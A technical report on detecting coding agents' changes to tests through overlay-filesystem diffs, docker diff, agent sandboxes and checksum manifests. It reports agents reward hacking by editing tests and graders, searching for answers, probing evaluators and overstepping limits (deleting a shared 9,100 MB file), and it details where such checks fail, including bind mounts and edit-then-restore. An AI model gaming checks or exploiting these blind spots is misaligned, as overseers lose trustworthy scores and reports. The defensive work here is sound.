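# Detecting changes to tests by coding agents with filesystem diffs, checksums and git status

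## Why tests are checked after an agent has worked

A coding agent is a language model that reads and edits files and runs commands to complete a task, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature. Researchers and companies mostly judge its work by running tests, small programs that call the code and compare the result with an expected one. The tests are often in a directory that the agent can write to. An agent that changes them can turn a failing result into a passing one without fixing the code, so people who run agents have reason to check afterward whether the tests still match the ones they supplied. They can read the changes that a layered filesystem has stored, compare checksums from before and after the work, or query the version-control system git.

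In this report, an *episode* is one run of an agent on one task. The *harness* is the software that sets up the task, runs the agent and collects the result. The *grader* is the tests and scripts that score the agent's final work. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, Anthropic's January 2026 guide for engineers, uses mostly the same terms, though it calls an episode a "trial". It also distinguishes what an agent reports from the *outcome*, the state it leaves behind. If an agent says it has booked a flight, for example, the outcome is whether the database holds a reservation. For a coding agent, the outcome is a set of files.

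### How tests score an agent

*SWE-bench* (2023), a benchmark that takes its tasks from real bug reports on GitHub, set a common pattern. Its harness installs the project as it stood before the developers' fix, applies the developers' changes to the tests, applies the agent's changes, and runs the test script. Every test on two lists must pass: FAIL_TO_PASS, which holds tests that fail on the broken project and should pass once it is repaired, and PASS_TO_PASS, which holds tests that already passed and should still pass. Under the protocol in *Characterizing the Failure Modes of LLMs in Resolving Real-World GitHub Issues* (2026), an attempt also fails if a single test fails.

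Some of these tests are faulty before an agent starts work, and a check for changed files will not find those faults. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified*, from February 2026, describes an audit of 27.6% of a widely used version of the benchmark, focused on problems that models often failed. At least 59.4% of the audited problems had tests that reject correct solutions.

Test scores are still the standard signal in both training and evaluation. *The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026) describes the pass/fail result as the reward that developers widely regard as most reliable for this sort of task, but points out that it depends only on the final state of the repository. A patch gets the same passing score whether the agent debugged the code honestly, copied the developers' fix from the internet, or modified a test. This does lasting damage in training, because the reward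 reinforces whatever the agent did to get it.

### Why the agent can write to the tests

Some harnesses lock the tests or restore the originals before grading, but many leave them writable because agents need to run them while working, and test runs commonly write caches and reports. A failing test is often an agent's best clue to what is still broken.

An agent's job often includes changing tests, too. If a program's intended behaviour changes, a test that checks for the old behaviour has to change with it. *Testing with Coding Agents* (Milanese, Salzano and colleagues, 2026) covers 114,134 merged pull requests (sets of proposed changes that developers had reviewed and accepted) in 391 Java projects. Of the pull requests that involved a coding agent, 60.1% changed test code, compared with 59.4% of the others. But the agents' contributions were more likely to add tests, and less likely to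 modify or delete existing ones, than human contributions of the same size in the same project.

Other studies report lower figures, partly because they measure different things. Moran (2026), in *Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests*, examined 4,882 agent-written pull requests in Java and Python and found test changes in 49.6% of those that changed code. *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* (2026) looked at individual commits and found that 23% of agent commits add or modify test files, compared with 13% of non-agent commits. By any of these measures, agents routinely change test files.

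SWE-bench-style grading protects only some of the files. *FrogNano* (2026), on training a small coding agent, classes it as reward hacking when an agent weakens an existing test file that the developers' hidden test changes do not cover. Such an edit survives grading and may suppress failures among the PASS_TO_PASS tests. More is exposed when the workspace contains the entire grader. In *RewardHackingAgents*, Atinafu and Cohen (2026) study agents that train machine-learning models and can patch the evaluation script and even the reference code for the metric.

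A passing test run proves less if the agent can edit the tests. It still shows that the code and the tests agree, but the agent may have changed the tests rather than the code to make them agree. So a pass no longer shows that the code meets the task author's standard, even as far as the original tests captured it.

*Reward hacking* means getting a high score without doing the intended task. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) describes it as satisfying a task's checks while violating its intent. *Tampering* is a narrower term for changing tests, the grader or their configuration so that the work is judged by a different standard. A changed file is evidence of tampering but not proof.

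The relevant intent is that of whoever set the task. The US standards institute NIST took this position in late 2025, saying that whether a model understood it was breaking a rule does not matter for the validity of a measurement. A score obtained through a loophole may not carry over to other settings, and it puts models that keep to the task at a disadvantage in any comparison.

### How often agents cheat

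Some models cheat far more often than others. In December 2026 the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, the security company Gray Swan's public record of its own safety tests, listed agents as cheating in 0.8% of runs for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 8.0% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6% for Gemini 4 Hydrogen. Each figure is a mean over 25 scenarios built on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the worst result was 62.8%, for Gemini 3.8 Flash. The confidence intervals are wide. Claude Opus 5.5's rate of 4.1%, for example, has an interval from 1.2% to 7.8%.

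These figures cover much more than edited tests. Gray Swan counts tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary that the agent should respect. Faisal describes an agent that was told to free up space in a shared build cache and deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using. Comparing test files would not detect that, or most of what the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found in its cybersecurity exercises. Every model in AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (July 2026) tried to cheat some of the time, commonly by searching the internet for solutions, attacking systems outside the exercise, or probing the evaluation software for the answer.

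Agents can cheat on coding tasks without editing the test files. In *Truthgate*, Ghosh (2026) gave three Claude 5.5 models tasks whose visible tests no correct solution could pass, so any pass was a cheat. Sonnet cheated on 21.7% of the tasks, Opus on 2.8% and Haiku on 1.7%, and none of the cheats left an edited test behind. The wording of instructions also affects how often agents cheat. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) told agents that work passing the visible tests would count as accepted, and 33% cheated in the first round, before seeing any teammate's submission.

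Figures for tampering alone are scarcer and harder to compare:

- An automated review by the Qwen Team of training runs with one of their own models found tampering with test expectations in 3.69% of runs and tampering with the evaluation harness in 8.25%. Those runs passed less often than average (47% and 41%, against 60% overall). The team had already hardened the environment, so the edits may simply not have paid off. It is also possible that agents resort to them mainly when they are stuck, and a correlation cannot separate the two.
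- Atinafu and Cohen report attempts on the evaluator in half of all episodes with agents that had no instruction to tamper. Their models were TinyLlama and a version of Qwen, a long way from the current frontier, and they counted any patch to the evaluation script as an attempt, whatever its purpose.
- Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 complaints about agents from public posts. A language-model classifier labelled 217 of them reward hacking and 45 test tampering. These are unverified reports from people who chose to post, so they give no rate per episode. They do suggest that users run into the problem outside laboratories.

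In AISI's experiments, models did not consistently acknowledge their attempts when asked, and Efroni notes that human inspection and language-model judges can both be unreliable. Comparing files is appealing mainly because it doesn't require trusting the agent's account or judging what the agent meant, but for the same reason the result needs interpreting.

### The check in its general form

Every method of this kind compares two states. Before the agent acts, the harness records the state of certain files; this record is the *baseline*, S0. The agent works. After its last action the harness records the state again, as S1. The *watched set*, W, consists of the files and directories that the check compares. For each path p in W, the state S0(p) may include the file's contents, its permissions and other attributes, or the bare fact that no such file exists. The set of differences is then

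D = { p in W : S0(p) ≠ S1(p) }

and the check raises a *tamper flag* if D contains anything at all.

The check has to treat "absent" as a state so that it can detect new files. For the same reason, W has to name directories, not just the files in them at the start. The harness should record S1 before grading, because the grader may write files when it runs, and a later snapshot would include those changes along with the agent's. The agent must not be able to rewrite the baseline, S0, because the comparison is only meaningful if S0 is intact.

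Atinafu and Cohen's detector for evaluator tampering has a very small W. The harness copies the task into a fresh workspace for each episode so that nothing left over from an earlier run can be mistaken for this agent's work. It then checks whether the evaluator's hash, a short fingerprint computed from the file's contents, has changed.

The check can make two kinds of error. A *false positive* is a flag in an episode without tampering, for instance when the agent correctly updates an outdated test. The file did change, but the change was not tampering. A *false negative* is an episode with tampering but no flag. This happens when the altered file lay outside W, the recorded state left out the attribute that changed, or the difference was gone by the time the harness recorded S1. Cheating without tampering, like the passes in Ghosh's experiment, is neither kind of error, because the check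 is meant to detect only tampering.

The Qwen Team also applies the terms "false positive" and "false negative" to the tests themselves, where a false positive is a wrong solution that passes. In the worst case, an agent alters a test and the wrong solution passes (a false positive of the tests), but the check doesn't detect the change (a false negative of the check).

Atinafu and Cohen report no false positives in any of their conditions, with 120 control episodes per condition and model. But their control agent made no edits, so it could hardly trigger a detector of edits. They also label an episode inconclusive, not compromised, when the reported score disagrees with the trusted one and no other evidence points to tampering. That rule seems sensible, but neither it nor the lack of false positives shows how well the detector would work with honest agents that update tests in 60% of their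 contributions.

### An example: the pricing project

A small invented project makes the differences between methods easier to follow. It is a Python program that computes the price of an order, and the agent's task is to fix a bug in that calculation. The project has five files at the start, besides the compiled copies that Python keeps of its own accord:

- `src/pricing.py`, the source file with the bug;
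- `tests/test_pricing.py`, the test file;
- `tests/expected_totals.json`, the totals that the tests expect for a set of sample orders;
- `pyproject.toml`, the project's settings, including some for the test runner pytest;
- `.gitignore`, a list of files that git should leave out of its reports.

A plausible first choice for W is everything under `tests/`, plus `pyproject.toml`. The episode produces seven traces, some of which may not remain at the end. Pytest automatically loads the new file in the fourth row if it finds it in the test directory.

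| No. | File | At S0 | During the episode | At S1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `src/pricing.py` | Faulty calculation | The agent fixes the calculation | Corrected text |
| 2 | `tests/expected_totals.json` | One expected total is 108 | The agent changes that total | The total is 110 |
| 3 | `tests/test_pricing.py` | Original text | The agent edits the file, then restores the text | Original text |
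| 4 | `tests/conftest.py` | Absent | The agent creates this configuration file | Present |
| 5 | Bytecode caches in `__pycache__` directories under `src/` and `tests/`, which `.gitignore` lists | Older compiled copies | Python rewrites them when the agent runs the tests | Newer compiled copies |
| 6 | `scratch.py`, in the project's top directory | Absent | The agent creates the file, then deletes it | Absent |
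| 7 | A settings file in the home directory, outside the project | Original settings | The agent changes a setting | Changed settings |

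## The upper layer of an overlay filesystem as a record of changes

An overlay filesystem lets a harness collect an agent's changes as they happen. It combines two directory trees into a single view, in which the agent works. The *lower layer* holds the original files, and the *upper layer* is a separate directory that receives every change. After the episode, the lower layer still holds the baseline, S0, and the upper layer holds the agent's changes. Containers, the isolated environments in which many harnesses run agents, often use overlays already, so the record may exist even if nobody planned to use it.

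### How an overlay mount works

Brown's *Overlay Filesystem*, the Linux kernel's documentation of the feature, describes a mount that uses four directories. For the pricing project, the command might be:

```
mount -t overlay overlay \
  -o lowerdir=/original,upperdir=/changes,workdir=/work /project
```

Here `/original` contains the project's starting files and `/changes` is empty. The kernel needs `/work`, an empty directory on the same filesystem as `/changes`, for internal use. The combined view appears at `/project`, the *merged* directory. The agent should be able to reach only this one of the four directories, because it could edit the record in `/changes` or the baseline in `/original` if it had access to them.

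When a program opens a path in the merged directory, the kernel looks for the name in both layers. If the upper layer has a file of that name, the program gets that file, and any lower file of that name is hidden. If only the lower layer has the file, the program gets the original. If both layers have a directory of that name, the kernel merges the two lists of names but takes permissions and other attributes only from the upper directory.

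Reading a file doesn't change the upper layer. The kernel doesn't even update the last-access time of a file that is still in the lower layer. An agent could therefore read a file of expected answers without leaving a trace in the upper layer.

The kernel performs a *copy-up* when a program first opens a lower file for writing, changes metadata such as its owner or permissions, or creates a hard link to it (a second name for the same file). The kernel first creates any missing parent directories in the upper layer. It then creates the file there with the same owner, permissions and modification time, copies the data, and finally copies the extended attributes, which are small named values attached to a file. After that, programs work directly on the copy, with almost no involvement from the overlay.

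The kernel cannot delete a file from the lower layer, so it puts a *whiteout* in the upper layer. This is a marker, usually a device file numbered 0/0, that hides the lower file of the same name and does not appear in the merged directory. Some tools that build layers use an empty file with a particular extended attribute for the same purpose, so a program that reads layers should recognise both forms. If an agent deletes a directory and then creates another with the same name, the kernel marks the new directory as *opaque* with an extended attribute and ignores the lower directory of that name, to hide the old one's contents.

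To rename a file from the lower layer, the kernel copies it up, moves the copy to its new name and leaves a whiteout at the old one. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, point out that this takes more work for larger files, even though the contents stay the same. By default, the kernel refuses to rename a directory from the lower layer and returns the error it gives for a move between filesystems. Programs such as `mv` respond by copying the whole tree and deleting the original. A renamed test directory then looks like one deleted directory and one new one.

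### From an upper layer to a list of changes

With L for the lower layer and U for the upper, a harness can turn these markers into a list of added, modified and deleted paths as follows:

1. Walk through U and put the path of every file, directory and whiteout on a list of candidates, T.
2. Wherever an entry in U hides a directory in L, add every path that L has beneath that directory. The entry may be a whiteout, an opaque directory, or a file that has taken the directory's place.
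3. For each path p in T, look up S0(p) in L and S1(p) in the merged directory.
4. If p was absent and is now present, report it as added. If it was present and is now absent, report it as deleted. If it was present both times but its state differs, report it as modified. Otherwise leave it out of the list of changes.

For a watched set W, the differences are then

D = { p in T ∩ W : S0(p) ≠ S1(p) }

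The harness can skip any file in W that has no entry in U and that nothing in U hides, because that file is still the original. This avoids much of the reading when an agent edits four files in a project of ten thousand. The record also covers the whole mount, so people who keep both layers can widen W months later and recheck old episodes.

Step 3 reads the final state through the merged directory, not directly from U, so that the kernel interprets its own markers. If the mount has several lower layers, as container mounts usually do, the harness can mount those layers without an upper one to get a read-only view of S0. Step 4 also handles a whiteout that hides nothing, since the path is absent both before and after. A December 2015 report in the Linux kernel Bugzilla describes such a whiteout, which appeared when someone moved a file into a directory that existed only in the upper layer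 and then deleted the file.

All of the agent's processes must have stopped before the harness reads the layers, because a process with a file open can keep writing to it. The harness should also read the layers before the grader starts. It can keep the grader's changes separate from the agent's by unmounting the overlay and mounting it again with the agent's upper layer as the topmost lower layer and an empty directory as the new upper layer. The grader can then read the agent's work, while any changes it makes are written to the new upper layer.

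### Files that the agent touched but did not change

A file's presence in the upper layer shows that a program requested write access to it or changed its metadata, but not that its contents are different. Brown notes that a copy-up can turn out to be unnecessary, for example when a program opens a file for both reading and writing and then modifies nothing. A code formatter that opens every file this way could fill the upper layer with exact copies of the tests, and a harness that treated every copied file as modified would flag them all as tampered with.

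So the harness has to compare each copied file with its original, byte by byte or by checksum. Its designers also have to decide which attributes count as part of a file's state. Permissions probably should, since a test script that has lost its execute permission may no longer run. Modification times are less useful, because saving a file with identical text updates its time without changing what the tests check.

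Two optional features make the upper layer harder to read:

- *Metadata-only copy-up.* With the `metacopy` option on, a change of owner or permissions copies only the file's metadata. The upper file carries an attribute that marks it as having no data of its own, and the kernel copies the data later if a program opens the file for writing. A reader that compared the two files directly, without the merged view, would find that the test's entire text had gone, when only its permissions had changed.
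- *Directory redirects.* With `redirect_dir` on, the kernel can rename a lower directory without copying what is in it. It copies up the directory alone, stores the original location in an attribute and moves the directory to its new name. The files inside have new paths but no entries of their own in U, so step 1 would not find them. The harness has to add every path that the merged directory shows beneath a redirected one.

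A harness that controls the mount can switch both features off, which makes the upper layer simpler to read but requires more copying. Otherwise, anything that reads the layer must check for the attributes, whose names begin with `trusted.overlay.` on most mounts and `user.overlay.` on mounts that use the `userxattr` option. Archiving an upper layer requires a tool that preserves extended attributes. Without them, an opaque directory looks like an ordinary one, and files that the agent deleted seem to still exist.

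### What `docker diff` reports

The `docker diff` command in Docker, a widely used program for running containers, produces a similar list. It prints the paths that differ from when the container was created. According to Docker's reference page, the letter beside each path is A for added, D for deleted or C for changed. Docker's *OverlayFS storage driver* describes the read-only image from which a container starts as the lower layer and the container's writable layer as the upper one.

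With Docker's long-standing overlay2 driver, the command compares the container's whole directory tree with that of its parent layer. It used to read the upper layer directly, but McGowan, in *Update overlay2 to use naive diff for changes*, replaced that code because it mishandled opaque directories. Go's package documentation describes a more direct method in BuildKit, Docker's build engine, which computes changes from the upper directory and uses a separate mounted view to handle opaque directories. Anyone who writes a layer reader should test it on a directory that has been deleted and created again, since Docker's own developers got this case wrong.

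The tree comparison looks at attributes, not contents. The code, in Debian's *changes_linux.go*, walks through both trees in parallel, skips any path whose inode number (the filesystem's internal identifier for a file) and device number are the same in both, and collects attributes such as size, permissions and times for the rest. In *archive.ChagesDir()*, an early version of the comparison, Larsson explains that it ignores attributes that copying alone can change, such as the inode number and the time of the last metadata change. A later modification time still counts as a difference, so a test file that an agent edited and then restored is likely to appear with a C even though its text is the same as before. The comparison could also miss changed contents if the attributes happened to match. Comparing the contents with the copy in the image solves both problems.

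Some of the output is unrelated to the agent's edits. Docker's sample output, from a container that runs the nginx web server, has 19 lines. Eight are additions, such as log files and a process-ID file in `/run`, and eleven are marked as changed, including `/run`. A directory can be marked as changed only because something inside it changed.

The command lists changes since Docker created the container, which may be well before the agent's first action. If the harness installs packages or applies test changes inside the container before then, those changes appear in the list too. Saving an earlier list just before the agent starts helps only partly, because a path in both that list and the final one may or may not have changed again. Building the setup into the image is cleaner because it makes the lower layer exactly S0.

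Docker Engine 29.0 and later use a different image store by default and treat overlay2 as a legacy driver. Developers whose harness depends on the details of the output should check them on the Docker version they run.

### The pricing project in an overlay

Suppose that the overlay covers the pricing project's directory and nothing else, as in the mount command above, and that the optional features are off. At the end of the episode the seven traces look like this:

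| No. | File | What the upper layer holds | Result of the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `src/pricing.py` | A copy with the corrected calculation | Modified, but outside W |
| 2 | `tests/expected_totals.json` | A copy with a total of 110 | Modified |
| 3 | `tests/test_pricing.py` | A copy with the original text | Touched, not changed |
| 4 | `tests/conftest.py` | The new file | Added |
| 5 | Bytecode caches | The newer compiled copies | Modified; those under `tests/` are in W |
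| 6 | `scratch.py` | Nothing | Not on the list |
| 7 | Settings file in the home directory | Nothing | Not on the list |

The check raises a tamper flag because of the expected total, the new configuration file and the caches under `tests/`. The caches alone would raise it, so a usable check needs a rule for generated files.

The third row follows from the documented rules. When the agent opened `tests/test_pricing.py` for writing, the kernel put a copy in the upper layer. None of the rules removes a copy whose contents match the original again, and the overlay does little to track a file after copying it up, so it would not detect the match. If the agent had restored the test by deleting and recreating it, the new file would also be in the upper layer. In both cases, the file in the upper layer is evidence that something wrote to the test, which comparing only the contents at S0 and S1 would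 not provide, but the altered text is lost.

The agent created `scratch.py` in the upper layer and later deleted it. The file never existed in the lower layer, so the kernel had no original to hide and left no whiteout. At most, the parent directory remains, because the kernel may have copied it up to hold the new file. In this example the parent is the project's top directory, which is the root of the mount and exists in the upper layer anyway. If the agent had put the file in another directory that it never otherwise wrote to, an empty copy of that directory would be the only sign.

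### Writes that go around the overlay

The settings file in the last row is missing because it is outside the mount. An overlay over the container's whole root directory would normally include it, but some directories may still belong to other filesystems. A *bind mount* makes a directory from the host machine appear inside the container. A *volume* is storage that Docker manages separately so that it can outlast the container. A *tmpfs* is a temporary filesystem in memory, often used for `/tmp`. Writes to any of these never reach the overlay's upper layer. Docker recommends volumes for write-heavy programs because volumes bypass the storage driver.

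If a harness supplies its tests through a bind mount, perhaps to avoid rebuilding an image every time a test changes, `docker diff` will list no changed tests, however much the agent has edited them. The harness can guard against this by listing every mount that the agent can write to and checking that each watched path is in the overlay. Any path that isn't needs a separate baseline or a read-only mount.

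Agents sometimes write outside the project directory. Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports, from February 2024 to March 2026, of coding agents misusing their access to files. Of the 207 reports with confirmed harm or a demonstrated attack, 42% involved files outside the project directory: system files, the user's own files, or secrets such as passwords and keys. People report cases that went badly, so 42% is not an estimate of how often this happens in ordinary use. Agents also have legitimate reasons to write outside the project, since package managers and other tools keep files in shared directories.

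### Filesystems built for agents

Several recent systems adapt the same idea for agents, keeping changes separate from the original files. They were designed mostly to protect users' files or let agents undo mistakes, and the ability to check for altered tests is a by-product.

*AgentFS with copy-on-write overlay filesystem*, from the database company Turso, introduces a system that stores an agent's changes in a SQLite database. *Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) describes a sandbox that needs no administrator rights and can redirect an agent's writes into an upper directory. *DeltaBox* (Dong, Du and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built for agents that explore many possible solutions. It can return files and running programs to an earlier state within milliseconds. Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS, a Linux filesystem that holds back all of an agent's changes until the user accepts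 them.

| System | What it records | Intermediate states | Writes outside the project | Measured cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentFS | New and modified files, deletions, tool calls | Through copies of the database | Blocked, apart from some allowed paths that the overlay does not cover | No figure in Turso's guides |
| Sandlock | Writes captured in an upper directory | None within a sandboxed run | Denied unless the policy allows the path | About 5 ms to start; no separate figure for capturing files |
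| DeltaBox | A layer of changed files for each checkpoint, plus the memory of running programs | At every checkpoint | Possible, but not recorded | 10.83 ms per checkpoint, 1.86 ms to go back |
| YoloFS | Changed files and a journal of operations | After every command by default | Recorded; may need the user's permission | File reads and writes within 2% of ordinary ext4 |

AgentFS is the closest to the plain overlay. Turso's *Copy-on-Write Overlays* explains that the first write to an existing file copies the whole file into the database, that deleting a file creates a whiteout, and that a rename counts as a deletion and a creation. `agentfs diff` lists the differences from the original directory. Turso's *Audit Filesystem Changes* says that AgentFS records every file operation and tool call, but the two commands it demonstrates show less detail. One lists tool calls in order, and the other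 lists the net changes to files. A file that an agent edited and restored through a shell script might not stand out in either output.

AgentFS makes most of the machine read-only, so the agent could not change the settings file in the pricing example if it were in an ordinary part of the home directory. But Turso leaves some directories writable because agents and their tools need them, including `~/.local`, `~/.npm` and the coding agent's own settings. Writes there and in `/tmp` bypass the overlay and change the real files. Some of these directories contain configuration, and a check that relied on `agentfs diff` alone would miss changes to it.

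Sandlock intercepts system calls, the requests that programs make to the kernel. A supervising process redirects writes to the upper directory and merges the two layers when the agent lists a directory. At the end, Sandlock commits the changes, discards them or keeps them for inspection, depending on the user's policy. Keeping the changes is the useful setting for checking whether the agent changed the tests. Wang and Zheng also tested Sandlock's access limits with ten cases of allowed and forbidden actions, and all ten matched the policy.

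The supervisor adds time to every file operation it handles, and the 5 ms startup figure does not include this delay. The closest measurement is for network messages that go through the same supervisor, where a round trip took 55 microseconds instead of 20. The delay for file operations may be larger or smaller, and it would be more noticeable in a test suite that opens thousands of files than in a short script. Sandlock can also use a separate filesystem, BranchFS, which captures writes without going through the supervisor each time.

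#### Snapshots between steps

An upper layer keeps only the latest version of each file. If the agent altered `tests/test_pricing.py` and then restored it, the layer cannot show the altered version, or whether the agent changed an expected total before or after seeing a test fail. This may not matter for the final grade, because a restored test checks the same things as the original. It matters more if somebody relies on a test run from the middle of the episode, or wants to know how the agent arrived at its result. Zhong and colleagues cite three reports in which agents changed assertions, the statements in a test that specify the correct result, to make the tests pass. A record of each step would show when such an edit happened and what the agent did next.

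Ordinary overlays can record each step separately if the harness freezes the upper layer after each one and puts a new, empty layer on top. Each frozen layer then contains the files written in one step. But Linux fixes the list of layers when it mounts the overlay. Changing the list requires unmounting, which Dong and colleagues observe is impossible while the agent has a file or working directory open. The number of layers is also limited. In Zhong and colleagues' tests, OverlayFS, the kernel's standard overlay filesystem, failed at about 50 snapshots because the text of the mount command became too long. The kernel itself allows more (Dong and colleagues give the cap as 500 layers), and newer kernels let programs add layers one at a time, which should avoid the length problem. File lookups still get slower as the stack grows.

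DeltaBox changes the kernel's overlay code so that it can switch layers while the agent is running. If the agent has written anything since the last checkpoint, the system freezes the current upper layer and adds a new one. A checkpoint takes 10.83 ms, of which the filesystem accounts for 0.07 ms. Most of the rest is spent copying the state of the running program, which a check on test files doesn't need. The checkpoint happens while the agent waits for the language model to reply, so it adds no noticeable delay. The layers are also small. In the runs that Dong and colleagues analysed, an average step changed about 0.005% of the filesystem's contents.

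DeltaBox can also skip most of the checkpointing work for commands that only read files, such as searches. It classifies commands by their text, which doesn't reliably predict what they will do, so it still freezes the layer whenever the upper directory contains a write. A harness that audits tests should likewise check what was written to disk, regardless of what the command appeared to be for.

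DeltaBox's checkpoints also matter for grading because they keep the agent's changes separate from those made by test runs. In a long exploration, caches and temporary files from the tests would otherwise pile up and affect later steps. DeltaBox takes a checkpoint before the tests, runs them, collects the result and returns to the checkpoint. This protects only the task's repository. All the branches the agent explores share the files elsewhere in the virtual machine, which DeltaBox neither saves nor restores. A changed setting in the home directory would survive a return to an earlier state and could influence every later test run.

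YoloFS covers the whole filesystem, so it would record that change. It stores the contents of changed files in one place and keeps a separate journal of each operation that stages a new version of a file, deletes a file or renames one. After each command it adds a marker to the journal, and if a later command writes to a file that has already changed, YoloFS makes a new copy and keeps the old version. This avoids the growing stack of layers. In the pricing project, the journal would include the creation and deletion of `scratch.py`, which leave no trace in an ordinary overlay.

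YoloFS would also keep the altered version of `tests/test_pricing.py`, provided the agent edited and restored the file in separate commands. Within a single command, YoloFS writes repeatedly to the same copy, so only the last text remains. DeltaBox likewise misses edits that are made and undone between checkpoints. More frequent snapshots would miss fewer of these edits, and a log of individual writes would record them all, but would use more storage and time.

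YoloFS also lets the agent inspect the changes and return to an earlier snapshot. The journal keeps the abandoned steps, so going back does not erase the evidence, and the agent cannot accept its own changes for the user or alter its own permissions. Zhong and colleagues tried the system on 11 small projects in which a routine command did hidden damage. In one, running the tests also deleted the *fixtures*, the sample data that tests depend on. Claude Code missed the damage without YoloFS. When it received a list of changed files after each command, it detected the damage and went back in eight of the 11 projects, including this one. A harness that checked only the files left at the end of an episode might have flagged the missing fixtures as tampering, although the agent had only run the tests it was given.

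Zhong and colleagues compared the speed of YoloFS and OverlayFS with that of ext4, a standard Linux filesystem. For a 1 GB file already in the upper layer, OverlayFS was 15% slower at sequential writing and 23% slower at reading data already in memory. In a longer test that repeatedly edited and built the Linux kernel, with a snapshot at each step, OverlayFS took 18% longer than YoloFS. A harness that only compares the start of an episode with the end doesn't need those snapshots. If it already runs agents in containers with an overlay, the additional work is to read the upper layer once and compare the files in it with their originals.

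## Checksums of tests and configuration before and after an episode

To compare checksums, a harness only has to read the files twice, once before the agent's first action and once after its last. This works on any filesystem, including in harnesses that don't use an overlay. An overlay records only the writes that pass through its mount, whereas checksums can also cover tests in a bind mount or settings in the home directory, as long as the harness can read them.

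Using checksums to detect changed files is much older than coding agents. *The Design and Implementation of Tripwire* (Kim and Spafford, 1993) describes a program they wrote at Purdue University in 1992, after a series of break-ins in which intruders had left hidden ways back into the machines. Tripwire saved a checksum of each system file in a database, recomputed the checksums at regular intervals, and reported any differences to administrators. An agent harness has an easier job in one respect, because the untrusted work begins and ends at known times.

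### What a matching digest shows

A *cryptographic hash function* turns an input of any length into a short, fixed-length output called a *digest*. The same input always gives the same digest, and changing a single character gives an unrelated digest. SHA-256, a common choice, produces 256 bits, usually written as 64 hexadecimal characters.

There are more possible files than digests, so some different files must share a digest. A good hash function H makes such files infeasible to find, in two senses. *Collision resistance* means that nobody can find two different inputs x and y with H(x) = H(y), even when free to choose both. *Second-preimage resistance* means that nobody can find a different y with the same digest as a given x.

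Checking tests depends mostly on second-preimage resistance. The original test exists before the agent starts, so a forged test would have to match a digest that the agent did not choose. For a digest of n bits, Kim and Spafford put the average number of attempts at 2^(n−1), which is 2^255 for SHA-256. Finding a collision takes far fewer attempts, around 2^128, because any two inputs with the same digest count. Collisions matter if the agent also wrote the original, for example if tests from one episode become the baseline for the next, because the agent could prepare two versions with the same digest in advance. Researchers have long been able to do this with MD5, an older function that Tripwire used, so there is no good reason to use it in a new harness.

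Accidental matches are not a practical concern. Among n different files there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, and each pair has a chance of 1 in 2^256 of sharing a SHA-256 digest. The probability of at least one collision is therefore about

P ≈ n(n − 1) / 2^257

The probability that any two of a million different files share a 256-bit digest is about 4 in 10^66. The chance of missing a changed test is smaller, because the check compares each file only with its own earlier version. If a million files changed, the probability that at least one kept its old digest would be about 9 in 10^72.

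Short checksums are less reliable. Kim and Spafford computed several kinds for 254,686 files from Purdue and Sun Microsystems. They counted 24,375 collisions with a 16-bit checksum, five with a 32-bit one, and none with any of three 128-bit functions. The 32-bit result is close to the roughly 7.6 colliding pairs expected by chance. An attacker using a workstation of the time could also forge a match for a 16-bit checksum in 0.42 seconds and for a 32-bit one in four hours.

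#### The weaknesses announced in December 2026

On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that they had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They named no algorithm, so the announcement alone does not rule out a problem with hash functions. The other public evidence suggests that the problem is elsewhere:

- The US National Security Agency (NSA) had asked operators three days earlier to list the algorithms they use for exchanging keys, signatures and certificates. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, infers from the algorithms it singled out that the problem is with 256-bit elliptic curves, which are unrelated to SHA-256 despite the shared number. Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, is less sure, because the agency's earlier guidance already preferred the same alternatives.
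- Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, collects guesses from other experts. Those that name an algorithm concern elliptic curves or RSA, another method based on public keys.
- According to OpenNET's *АНБ рекомендовало незамедлительно начать переход на постквантовые криптоалгоритмы* (2026), the NSA still permits SHA-384 and SHA-512, as well as a signature scheme called LMS in a version built on SHA-256. It would be odd for the agency to permit that version if it knew of a practical attack on SHA-256.
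- Anthropic and OpenAI say that the findings do not affect the US post-quantum standards. One of those standards, SLH-DSA, is a signature scheme built from hash functions, including SHA-256.

None of this is proof, but it gives no reason to stop using SHA-256 for test files. For extra caution, a harness could record a second digest from a different family of hash functions, such as SHA-3. Tripwire recorded two digests per file by default.

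### Why size and modification time are weaker evidence

Before Tripwire, administrators often kept a checklist of each file's length, owner and modification time. Kim and Spafford point out that a file's contents can change while all of these stay the same. In the pricing project, the agent changes an expected total from 108 to 110. Both numbers have three digits, so the file's size doesn't change.

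Changing a file normally updates its modification time, but programs can set that time to any value, and many do so for ordinary reasons. Archive tools, for example, restore the times of the files they unpack. A harness that hashes only the files whose size or modification time has changed will finish sooner, but it will miss any change that leaves both the same.

Modification times are still worth recording. If a test's digest matches its original but its modification time falls during the episode, something probably wrote to the file. Tripwire lets administrators choose which attributes trigger a report for each file or directory. A harness can similarly store the modification time without using it to flag tampering.

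### Building the manifest

A *manifest* is a list of the watched paths with the digest and attributes of each. A harness can build one as follows:

1. List every path in the watched set W, including directories and hidden files. Do not follow symbolic links, which are files that only point to another path. Sort the paths by their byte values, so that the order does not depend on the machine's language settings.
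2. Record each path's type and permissions. For a symbolic link, add the path it points to. For a regular file, add the SHA-256 digest of its contents.
3. Write each entry in a form that programs can read in only one way, for example by putting the length of each field in front of it. File names can contain spaces and even line breaks, which would make a simple text format ambiguous.
4. Join the entries in order and hash the result. This gives the *root digest*:

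R = H(e₁ ‖ e₂ ‖ … ‖ eₙ)

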